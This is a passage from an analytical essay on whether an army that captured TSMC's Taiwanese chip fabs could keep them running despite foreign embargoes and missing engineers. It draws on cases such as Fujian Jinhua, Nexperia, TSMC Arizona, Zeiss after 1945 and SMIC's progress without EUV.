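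Production stops when gas or resist runs out, even if the machines still work. Cutting off these materials could therefore keep a conqueror from running a captured fab for long, unless another supplier stepped in.

### Photomasks

A photomask can print thousands of wafers if technicians keep it clean. TSMC makes most of its own masks, but the blank plates for EUV masks come mainly from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. The machines that write and inspect the patterns also come from abroad.

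An army that captured TSMC's fabs undamaged would probably also find the masks for the chips then in production, including Nvidia's AI accelerators. It could keep printing those chips without new mask blanks, so losing access to foreign blanks and mask-making machines would have little effect in the first months. Later, the loss would prevent the army from introducing new designs, and damage to masks would gradually reduce the number of old designs it could print. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and these use many different masks. Damage to one mask could stop production of that chip until someone made a replacement.

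### Two kinds of software

The design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens is used mostly before a chip reaches production. If these companies cut off a conqueror, it would have trouble designing new chips for the captured fab, and more trouble developing a new process, but the fab could keep printing chips from its existing masks.

Fabs need process-control software every day. A fab may have dozens of etching chambers doing the same step with the same settings, but their behaviour slowly diverges. Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues (2025), who are engineers at Samsung, list ageing parts, changing recipes and the mix of products among the causes in *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They study software that scores how much one machine's behaviour differs from another's, so that engineers know which one to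 correct. Without such software, it would be very hard to tell which machine at which step had begun to ruin wafers.

Much of this software runs on computers inside the fab, and chipmakers write some of it themselves. A conqueror that captured the computers intact would probably have working copies, but it would lose updates, licence renewals and the suppliers' specialists, who can interpret faults that the local staff cannot. Liu's remark about diagnostic software is best understood as a point about these specialists. Losing the specialists would make the fab harder to maintain but would not stop it immediately, unless a supplier shut down its machines remotely.

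### An illustrative run-down

Suppose, using invented figures, that a captured fab has enough gas for 30 days, enough resist for 90 and enough spare parts for 180. Output stops on day 30, when the gas runs out, even though resist and parts remain. If the conqueror had stockpiled enough gas for 120 days, output would stop on day 90, when the resist ran out. Buying more resist would then help only until it expired. Running the fab at half speed might stretch 30 days of gas to 60, but would produce no more chips in total.

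Now suppose China can supply the gas and photoresist itself and lacks only ASML's help. The fab has 20 EUV scanners, which last 12 months on average without service. If a working scanner is equally likely to fail in any month, the number still working after *t* months is about 20 × e^(−*t*/12). That gives 12 scanners after six months, 7 after a year and 3 after two years.

A stock of spare parts delays the decline. Twenty scanners fail at a rate of about 1.7 a month (20 ÷ 12), so ten complete repair kits would keep all of them running for about six months. After a year, 12 scanners would still be running, compared with 7 without the kits.

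The conqueror could also strip broken scanners for parts. Suppose each scanner has five essential modules, all equally likely to fail, and technicians can move any of them to another scanner. After a year, about 16 of the 20 modules of each type would still work on average. The scarcest type would be down to about 14, so about 14 scanners could run, compared with 7 without stripping. But if the same module always failed first, say the droplet generator, all the broken scanners would need the same part and still only 7 could run. Moving the modules would also require people who could realign a machine that places patterns to within a few nanometres.

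The formula doesn't account for parts wearing out at a similar age. If they do, nearly all the scanners might run for most of a year and then fail within a few weeks of each other. A conqueror would get more chips at first, and could easily misjudge how well the plant was doing.

The same reasoning gives a rough answer for each input. None of these losses would stop an army from holding the plant.

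| What foreign suppliers withhold | What happens in the fab | Degree of capture it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Gases and other chemicals | Production stops once stocks run out, possibly within weeks | Running it |
| Photoresist | Production stops within months, as stocks run out or expire | Running it beyond the first months |
| EUV parts and service | Scanners fail over months or a few years | Maintaining it |
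| Parts for etching, deposition and inspection tools | Output and yield fall gradually | Maintaining it |
| Help with process-control software | Faults take longer to find and fix | Maintaining it |
| Mask blanks and mask-making tools | Old designs continue until their masks are damaged | Upgrading it, and eventually maintaining it |
| Design software | Chips already in production are unaffected | Upgrading it |

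### Fujian Jinhua

Governments have cut chip companies off from their suppliers in peacetime, though no army has captured a modern fab and then lost its suppliers. The best-known peacetime case is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that was preparing a new memory-chip plant for production in 2018. It was developing its process with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Micron, the American memory maker, accused the two of stealing its technology.

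On 29 October 2018, the US Commerce Department announced that American companies could no longer supply Jinhua without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew their support, and UMC suspended its joint work with Jinhua. Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* that production stopped within months. He also says that American officials had consulted Japan beforehand, since Japanese toolmakers were the only ones who might have replaced the American suppliers. An American court acquitted Jinhua of theft in February 2024.

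Jinhua's plans failed even though it had plenty of money, an intact building, many of its machines and its government's support, so its case supports both premises. But TSMC's fabs already have a working process, while Jinhua was still trying to start production, which is when a fab needs its toolmakers most. Jinhua also lost its process partner at the same time.

YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, is closer to TSMC in this respect because it was already producing in volume when American toolmakers withdrew their staff in October 2022, after new export rules. It survived, and IO+ reports that by 2026 it was one of two Chinese memory makers that had stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. But YMTC still had some foreign suppliers, so its survival doesn't show what a complete embargo would have done.

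### Nexperia

The Nexperia dispute shows what happens when one company's factories stop supplying each other. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes transistors and other simple chips, many of them for cars. It produces wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and packages most of its chips in Asia. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

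In late September 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia on national security grounds. In October, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Nexperia's Chinese units stopped following instructions from head office, and head office accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). The Chinese units said that head office had interrupted their wafer shipments. Honda and other carmakers had to stop producing some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

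Beijing lifted its export ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. But the company remained split. In September 2026, the Chinese side still could not get wafers from Europe, and the Dutch head office had no access to the Chinese packaging plants.

The head of Nexperia China told Yicai Global that the company began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. It worked with Chinese manufacturers and in July and August 2026 reached risk production, an early stage before a product has passed all its tests. He said that the Dongguan plant was gradually recovering and that the three main product lines would have an all-Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. He had reason to reassure his customers, but even by his account, replacing the wafers for some very simple chips took most of a year in a country with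 many factories that can make them.

More lawsuits followed in 2026. Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan in May, and in August the court there froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. In November, Nexperia brought a US$2 billion claim in the Netherlands against Wingtech and others, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Later in November, the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech said it would appeal (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

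The Nexperia case supports premise 1, because the Dongguan plant had buildings, machines and staff but still struggled without wafers. It also shows that a cut-off can outlast the government decisions that caused it. TSMC's wafer fabs and packaging plants are both in Taiwan, so a conqueror would instead be cut off from TSMC's foreign suppliers. ASML's parts would be much harder to replace than transistor wafers.

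### Would an embargo hold?

A critic can accept every claim about what the fab needs and still doubt premise 2. Some goods get through embargoes, and once China had taken Taiwan, suppliers and their governments might decide that refusing to sell would achieve nothing.

Chinese companies often get around the existing controls. Chinese fabs have upgraded older ASML scanners with parts from secondary channels and help from independent engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which cites the Financial Times. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei got thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC by ordering through other companies. It also describes an automated overhead track that carries wafers between two fabs of the Chinese foundry SMIC, so that the two effectively operate as one.

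Much of the trade is also legal. Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute says that slow Dutch controls gave them two years to stockpile equipment. McGuire (2025) told a US House committee that parts and servicing from companies in allied countries help advanced Chinese fabs maintain the tools they already have.

How much a leak would help depends on the input. A trading company can resell helium or photoresist without the producer knowing where it went. EUV parts are much easier to control because they come from one manufacturer that knows where its scanners are. DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production* argues that smuggling machines is no solution for China, since there are few of them and they need regular service. The Netherlands has banned the sale of EUV scanners to China since 2019,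 and the scanners in TSMC's fabs would be China's first large fleet.

Smuggled parts could still help keep running the scanners that China already held. If half the failures in the example above could be fixed this way, a scanner's mean life would double to 24 months, and 12 of the 20 would be working after a year. This could keep a captured fab running longer, but it would not provide the new machines needed for the next generation of chips.

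Foreign suppliers might openly resume sales, which is a more serious threat to premise 2 than smuggling. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government already opposes the MATCH Act, an American bill that would end ASML's servicing of DUV machines in China, and calls its reach into other countries unacceptable. The article also reports that ASML earns about a third of its revenue in China, and that China has threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. After a conquest, ASML would lose one of its largest customers, TSMC, unless it agreed to work in the captured fabs.

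An invasion would anger governments far more than a dispute about old scanners, so the suppliers would probably leave at first. Gases and resists would run out soonest, but they are also the easiest inputs to smuggle or buy elsewhere. ASML's help is the hardest to replace, but a conqueror might manage without it for a year or more. By then, the embargoing governments might be more willing to trade parts for chips because of their own chip shortage.

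## Engineers and knowledge that is not written down

Premise 3 of the uncapturability argument is that a fab, even with all its supplies, needs engineers whose knowledge an army does not seize along with the building. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people and teams hold it through practice and have not fully written it down. A captured fab would be useless without these engineers if nobody else could ever acquire their knowledge, but if others could acquire it in two years, the engineers' absence would only delay a conqueror.

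### What process engineers do

Every production step has a recipe, a list of settings such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. A process engineer is responsible for a few of these recipes and keeps adjusting them because the machines change as they age. If residue on the walls of an etching chamber makes the cuts slightly too shallow, the engineer can run the step longer, stop the machine for cleaning, or ask a colleague to compensate in a later step. Running the step longer might also widen the lines, so the right choice depends on how much error the later steps can tolerate.

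Engineers also match machines to one another. Software can flag an etching chamber that has drifted from the others, but somebody has to work out why it differs and whether it matters.

Tracing a defect takes more judgement. Suppose the final tests find dead chips in a ring near the edge of some wafers. The engineers look up the wafers' history, find that nearly all of them went through the same etching chamber weeks earlier, and open it and find a worn part. An engineer who has seen such a ring before might suspect the right chamber within an hour, while a newcomer could take weeks, during which the fab would keep making bad wafers. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has 60,000 in progress, so a fault that goes unnoticed until the final test can ruin many of them.

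Engineers raise yield by finding and fixing hundreds of small faults. For a chip with 1,000 independent steps, improving the success rate of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the yield from about 37% to about 90%. If one of those steps instead succeeds only 80% of the time, the yield falls to about 72%, and the engineers have to find that step among the thousand.

This is a simplification. Defects tend to cluster, and one faulty machine can damage several layers. Engineers can also correct some mistakes, for example by stripping off badly exposed resist and printing the layer again. Designers add spare circuits so that a chip can still work with a few defects.

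Another simple model assumes that fatal defects land at random, at an average of *D* per square centimetre. A chip of area *A* then has a probability of e^(−*AD*) of having none. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of about 90% if *D* were 0.1, and 74% if *D* were 0.3. An AI processor of 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100, would have a yield of 45% at the lower defect rate and 9% at the higher one. An occupier whose engineers were somewhat worse than TSMC's might therefore make phone chips at a tolerable yield but get very few large AI chips. Chipmakers reduce such losses by switching off the faulty parts of a big chip and using the rest, and an occupier could do the same.

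### Documents, people and teams

Some of a fab's knowledge is in documents and data, such as recipes, maintenance records and years of measurements. An occupier who captured the computers in working order could probably obtain most of it, unless the staff had deleted or encrypted the files.

Documents may not be enough, though. TSMC sued the Chinese foundry SMIC in 2006, and LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* quotes TSMC's complaint that SMIC had copied stolen information "typographical error for typographical error". The companies settled during the trial in 2009. SMIC remained years behind TSMC, so if the accusation was true, the documents were not enough for it to catch up. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that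 succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

An occupier would have one advantage over those laboratories because the working machines would already be there. TSMC runs several fabs with identical recipes and tools, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post that compares the practice to Intel's old "Copy Exactly" rule. Under that rule, engineers at a new plant copied even details that nobody could show to be important, because they couldn't be sure which details mattered. Some of what makes a fab work is therefore in how its machines are set up, and an army that took the plant undamaged would also get that setup.

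Some engineers know from experience what a ring of dead chips on a wafer probably means. Other knowledge exists only in teams, because no single person understands all the steps. An etching specialist knows whom to ask about the layer below, and TSMC's lithography engineers work with ASML staff who have seen the same fault in other customers' fabs. An occupier might keep the Taiwanese members of these teams, but ASML would probably withdraw its staff.

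It is uncertain how many of TSMC's engineers would stay. The company has more than 80,000 employees, most of them in Taiwan. More would still be there after a quick conquest than after a long war. Engineers who stayed might refuse to work, and those already abroad would be out of the occupier's reach.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a test of how long it takes to move this knowledge when its owner wants to. TSMC announced the project in May 2020, broke ground in 2021 and planned to start full production in 2024. It later postponed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported disputes over safety and management, which ended in an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023.

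The first fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. TSMC had sent technicians from Taiwan to help install the machines, along with many of the engineers who would run them. According to press reports in 2024, the site had about 2,200 staff, roughly half of them from Taiwan. TSMC also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to train in its Taiwanese fabs, many for a year or more.

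The plant's yields turned out well. Fortune reported in October 2024 that they were higher than in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix calls them comparable, and TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told Reuters that they were no worse than at the company's flagship plant in Taiwan, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) puts the yield at about 92% but gives no source. These claims seem to come mostly from TSMC, which has an interest in reassuring its customers and the American government. But Apple, Nvidia and AMD buy the plant's chips, and it would be hard for the plant to make a profit with poor yields. It made NT$16.14 billion (US$514 million) in 2025, its first full year of mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*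 (2026).

Arizona is therefore strong evidence that TSMC's skill can leave Taiwan, at least for an established process. The first fab makes 4 nm chips with a refined version of a process TSMC had been running in Taiwan since 2020, so the company had years to remove the faults before teaching the process to anyone else. Huang says TSMC always launches its newest technology in Taiwan and transfers it abroad later. TSMC has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022 but plans to start volume production in Arizona only in the second half of 2027. By then, according to TrendForce, Taiwan will have been making 2 nm chips in volume since the fourth quarter of 2025. Some of this lag is deliberate, because Taiwan's government wants to keep the newest processes at home.

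The expansion was going faster in 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC had finished building the second fab and planned to move in the machines in the fourth quarter. Machines for the third were due in September 2027, and workers were preparing the site of a fourth. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC has cut the time it takes to set up a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five as it has learned to deal with local suppliers and regulators. But TSMC still had trouble getting visas for foreign staff, and labour was still short.

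Some of the delay in Arizona had more to do with the United States than with chipmaking. Only 3% of American engineering graduates go into the chip industry (Morales, 2026, *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*). TSMC moved much faster in mainland China, where it broke ground on a plant in Nanjing in July 2016 and began shipping chips in the first half of 2018. That plant used an older and simpler process, but it suggests that a willing owner can build a fab and teach a new workforce to run it in about two years.

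An occupier who captured an intact fab would not have to build anything, so the time TSMC needs once the machines are in place is a better comparison. According to 3DTested, most tools take only hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer, and getting the first group of tools to work together takes months. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* says that qualifying the production lines and increasing output takes up to a year in total, and possibly longer for the most advanced chips. TSMC's own schedule for its second Arizona fab is similar.

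If TSMC's staff stayed and cooperated, the occupier would not need to train replacements, and the staff might restart an undamaged line well within a year. If they left, the occupier would have to bring in engineers from fabs in China. These engineers would know more about chipmaking than most of TSMC's new recruits in Arizona did, but hardly any of them have run EUV scanners in volume production. They would also lack the help that those recruits had from experienced colleagues, ASML's field staff and engineers in Taiwan who ran the same process every day. They would probably need at least a year, and several years seem more likely.

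### Liang Mong-song

Knowledge can also move when its owner tries to stop it. Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and helped develop its FinFET process, in which part of each transistor stands up like a fin to reduce current leakage. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head all its research and development, according to AppleInsider. He taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung and formally joined Samsung in 2011.

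TSMC took him to court. A report comparing Samsung's chips with TSMC's found that Samsung's increasingly resembled TSMC's over the 45, 32 and 28 nm generations, according to a magazine article reposted by valueinvesting2. The report listed seven key areas of the process in which the two were nearly identical. In one part of the transistor, Samsung's silicon-germanium alloy was diamond-shaped like TSMC's, while IBM's was U-shaped.

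In August 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), the court also barred him from disclosing information about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use it to recruit them. The ruling came too late to protect TSMC's lead. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, had admitted in January that the company would lose to Samsung in FinFET chips that year, and CDRinfo cites a Taiwanese magazine's report that Liang had played a key role in Samsung's win.

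It is hard to say how much of this was due to Liang. Samsung was selling 45 nm chips before he formally joined, so either he helped earlier, as TSMC suspected, or some of the resemblance had another cause. Samsung was already one of the world's best chipmakers, with its own fabs, machines and research staff.

Liang's next move is closer to China's position. He became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017, when the company was struggling with its 28 nm process. SMIC began producing 14 nm chips about two years later, and by 2022 analysts had found a 7 nm SMIC chip on the market. TSMC had been making 7 nm chips in volume since 2018. In a letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had advanced five generations in three years, which he said usually takes a decade or more. He was in a dispute with SMIC's board at the time and had reason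 to praise his own work, but SMIC's chips support his main claim.

SMIC could also still buy most of its machines and their servicing from abroad during those years, so Liang's success is weak evidence of what a company cut off from foreign suppliers could do. It does suggest that an experienced leader can save a competent company years of trial and error. Former ASML engineers have reportedly joined China's effort to build its own EUV machine, where their experience could save time in much the same way. An occupier of Taiwan might find hundreds of people with Liang's kind of experience and would need only some of them to cooperate.

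### Zeiss after 1945

Two occupiers held the Zeiss optical works at Jena, in eastern Germany, in quick succession. Brooks uses the works as an example of how looted machines lose value without the people who ran them, but both occupiers took people as well. American troops held Jena from April to June 1945. According to Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth's *The Company's History of ZEISS* (1996), they took patents, design documents and special equipment. ZEISS says in its own history that the Americans also took 77 leading scientists and engineers when they withdrew. An old ZEISS brochure gives the number as 126 men, including staff of the Schott glassworks.

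This group had some of the best optical knowledge in the world, but according to Zeiss Historica it went about a year without manufacturing resources. In October 1946, with help from Jena, it founded a new company at Oberkochen in West Germany. By the 1950s, Oberkochen was making Zeiss's traditional range again and developing new products. Its engineers could draw on Jena's help, because the two sites cooperated closely until 1953, according to DPMA's *In cooperation with science*. More than 1,600 other scientists, designers and skilled workers had left Jena for the West by 1961.

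The Soviet Union took over Jena in the summer of 1945. The plant had 12,251 machines, according to CIOS, a wartime Allied body that inspected German industry. In 1946 and 1947, the Soviets dismantled the production equipment and took more of the specialists to the USSR. The equipment nearly filled an optical plant at Krasnogorsk, near Moscow, and German specialists helped install it, according to the CIA's *Production at Zavod 393 at Krasnogorsk*, which the agency marked as unevaluated. Most of the Germans there later went home, and Soviet engineers took over most of their work, according to the CIA's *German and Soviet Personnel at Zavod 393, Krasnogorsk*, which lists staff up to January 1952.

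The Soviets moved production of the Contax, a camera made by a Zeiss affiliate in Dresden, to Kyiv. They ordered a new set of tools, had Germans build trial cameras with them in East Germany, and then shipped the tools to Kyiv along with German instructors. The first Kyiv cameras, in the late 1940s, used German parts, but by the early 1950s the plant was making every part itself.

Meanwhile, Jena had to start again. According to the CIA, the Soviets returned some of the dismantled machines in July and August 1947, many of them in too bad a condition to use. Even so, by the end of August, a section that had employed 6,000 people during the war was making aerial cameras again with 5,500. The whole plant took much longer to recover. According to the CIA's *Research and Development at Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1953), the dismantling had destroyed the plant's drawings and scientific data, and the staff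 spent until about the end of 1952 replacing them to get back to the technical level of 1945. They did little original research in that time, partly because so many leading scientists were in the USSR.

| Site | What it had to work with | What it could make, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Oberkochen | Leading specialists, but at first no factory | Nothing for about a year; the traditional range again by the 1950s |
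| Jena | A large workforce, but few good machines and no drawings | Aerial cameras by August 1947; back at its 1945 level by about the end of 1952 |
| Kyiv | New tools and German instructors | Cameras from German parts in the late 1940s; all parts made locally by the early 1950s |

All three sites were producing good instruments within a few years, though none had everything that Zeiss had before the war. Jena quickly resumed making aerial cameras, which suggests that an experienced workforce can restart a familiar product even with poor equipment. But the Soviet plants had German teachers, so their success doesn't show how useful the machines would have been without German instruction.

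Outdated designs were also less of a problem in optics than they are in chipmaking now. In 1952, Jena was making measuring instruments to pre-1945 designs, and customers still wanted them. Chipmakers introduce a new generation every two or three years, so a fab that took seven years to return to its old level would by then be two or three generations behind.

### Never, or years?

In each of these cases, other people were eventually able to acquire the knowledge. TSMC taught a new workforce in Arizona to match its yields in Taiwan. SMIC, with Liang's help, reached 14 nm in about two years and 7 nm in about five. Jena lost its records, machines and many of its best people, and took until 1952 to recover. Experienced people taught or led the others in every case, so we can learn from these cases how fast the knowledge spreads from person to person, but not whether an AI could learn it from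 data alone.

Premise 3 is therefore true in the sense that capturing the building does not automatically give an army the knowledge to run it. But this supports the conclusion only if acquiring that knowledge would take longer than the conqueror can wait. If most of TSMC's engineers cooperated, the plant might run with hardly any delay. If they were gone, even a skilled new team would probably need one to several years to make leading-edge chips at a good yield, and longer to develop the next process.

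How far a conqueror would lag also depends on how fast other chipmakers advance. TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan, so an invasion would slow leading-edge development in general, as well as the occupier's own progress. TSMC's engineers in Arizona could continue some of the work, much as the specialists at Oberkochen did, and Intel and Samsung would keep developing their own processes.

Losing the engineers would be most damaging if combined with an embargo. A fab with a 30% yield has to process three times as many wafers as one with a 90% yield to make the same number of working chips, so it uses about three times as much gas and photoresist. A new team would therefore use up the captured stocks while it was still learning, and some of the photoresist would expire before the team could use it well.

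## Whether China could replace the foreign suppliers

An embargo and a loss of engineers would stop a captured fab only until the conqueror found replacements. Premise 4 of the uncapturability argument is that the conqueror could not find them soon enough to be useful. It is the premise most likely to stop being true, because China has spent years paying its own companies to make the machines, materials and software that it buys abroad.

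### What Chinese companies can supply

Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share varies widely by type of machine. Chinese photoresist makers are much further behind, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, which mainly forecasts AI.

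| What the fab buys | Chinese companies' share in China |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition machines | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement machines | 25% |
| Lithography machines | 18%, mostly for old processes and packaging |
| Photoresist for DUV scanners | Below 1% |

These shares are only a rough guide to what China could do under an embargo. Most Chinese fabs make older chips, so a 40% share of etching machines doesn't mean China could equip 40% of a 3 nm line. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required at least half the equipment for new fab capacity to be domestic, which raises the shares even where foreign machines are better. But fabs that can still buy American machines often do, so the shares may understate how capable some Chinese machines are.

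China has world-class companies in etching and deposition. Naura, the largest, sold more equipment in 2025 than America's KLA. But in March 2026 the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC joined other industry leaders in calling China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for consolidation, so they had some reason to exaggerate.

China is much weaker in lithography. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun producing immersion DUV scanners. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. Aishengna's machines still need testing on production lines, and Tom's Hardware reports that many of their critical parts come from Japan, so an embargo could stop their production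 too.

The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project expects China to take until the mid-2030s, but its forecast is for a harder goal, using the scanners to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale.

Photoresist may be the most urgent gap, because a captured fab would run out of it within months. China is better placed for wafers. Several Chinese companies make 30-centimetre wafers, though mostly for less demanding chips. GlobalWafers, one of the five big suppliers, also has its headquarters and some of its plants in Taiwan. China imports most of its helium, but Russia, one of its main suppliers, would be unlikely to join an embargo.

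Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, can design advanced phone chips without current American software. It has released several since the United States cut it off, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study that took one of them apart. That chip, the Kirin 9030 of late 2025, used a single library of standard circuit parts, while TSMC's comparable process offers two. Ahmad and Wagner think this may reflect China's smaller choice of design tools and SMIC's smaller customer base.

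### How SMIC makes fine chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips with immersion scanners that cannot print their finest lines in one exposure. The smallest pitch, or distance from one line to the next, that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly 2*k*λ/*NA*, where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process. With a wavelength of 193 nm, an *NA* of 1.35 and a *k* of 0.28, this is about 80 nm. The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's most advanced process as of mid-2026, have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

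A fab can get below the limit by printing and etching every second line, then shifting the pattern and printing the lines in between. For the finest layers, SMIC appears to use a different method. It prints lines 128 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film so that it remains only on the two sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, and the remaining film forms twice as many lines, 64 nm apart. Repeating the process leaves lines 32 nm apart, the spacing Ahmad and Wagner found in the fins of SMIC's transistors. SMIC still needs further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps.

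SMIC's N+3 process is surprisingly dense. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than in TSMC's N6, a 2020 process that uses some EUV. But TechInsights, which had identified the process in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), found it well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes with this process, is also inefficient. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does integer calculations 20% faster on 1 watt. Some of this gap comes from core design.

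Each extra exposure takes scanner time. If a layer needs four exposures instead of the one that EUV would need, a scanner that can expose 200 wafers an hour finishes that layer on only 50 wafers an hour.

The extra steps can also lower the yield, mainly because the patterns may not line up. Suppose SMIC needs 1,200 steps where a fab with EUV needs 1,000. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the extra steps lower the yield only from about 90% to 89%. But if ten of the hardest layers each succeed only 97% of the time, the yield falls to about 65%. Tom's Hardware warns that yields in a chip's wiring can collapse once misalignment exceeds the design's tolerance.

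SMIC doesn't publish its yields. SemiAnalysis judged them good for an earlier 7 nm phone chip, while TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects N+3 yields to be too low for large AI chips. Both could be right, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. The Kirin 9030 measures 1.4 square centimetres. If 70% of such chips worked, only about 13% of 8-square-centimetre AI processors would work at the same density of random defects.

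China can accept poor yields if it has enough wafers. According to 3DTested, analysts projected that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 a month could be enough for several million AI chips a year. Still, 60,000 is less than a tenth of Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm, which the OECD puts at about 690,000 wafers a month.

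SMIC has therefore learned to do without EUV, but it still depends on ASML. China's 7 nm chips were made on DUV machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled from ASML, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. SMIC's progress is good evidence that Chinese engineers could learn to run a captured fab, but much weaker evidence that China could replace the fab's suppliers.

SMIC can probably advance somewhat further with these machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm chips, at a higher cost and with less room for error. Huawei is also stacking layers of logic, and says this will give it the density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031. But Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers, and by that measure one AMD chip due in 2026 is denser than Huawei's target for 2031.

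### After October 2022

In October 2022, new American rules restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. After American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, Chinese fabs had to keep their American machines running with their own staff, independent engineers and parts from unofficial sellers.

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign machines where they could and otherwise bought domestic ones. China imported about 180 DUV scanners between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 export controls and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, TrendForce reports. A TSMC logic fab would be harder to convert than YMTC's fabs, which make memory chips with many layers of stacked cells. Making these chips depends heavily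 on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest, and less on the finest lithography.

SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, within a year of the American withdrawal, and N+3 followed in 2025. According to American Affairs, SMIC had to push its foreign equipment to the limit to do this, as it was under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs. SMIC is also licensing both processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction. Hua Hong's 7 nm line should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

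Fabs that already had working machines could therefore survive losing the toolmakers' staff. This counts against the stronger versions of the argument that fabs can't be captured, in which a fab stops as soon as foreign experts leave. But the cut-off was only partial. ASML kept servicing most of its scanners in China, and Japanese companies kept selling photoresist. Even with that help, YMTC has taken four years to partly replace its American machines.

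### The Shenzhen prototype

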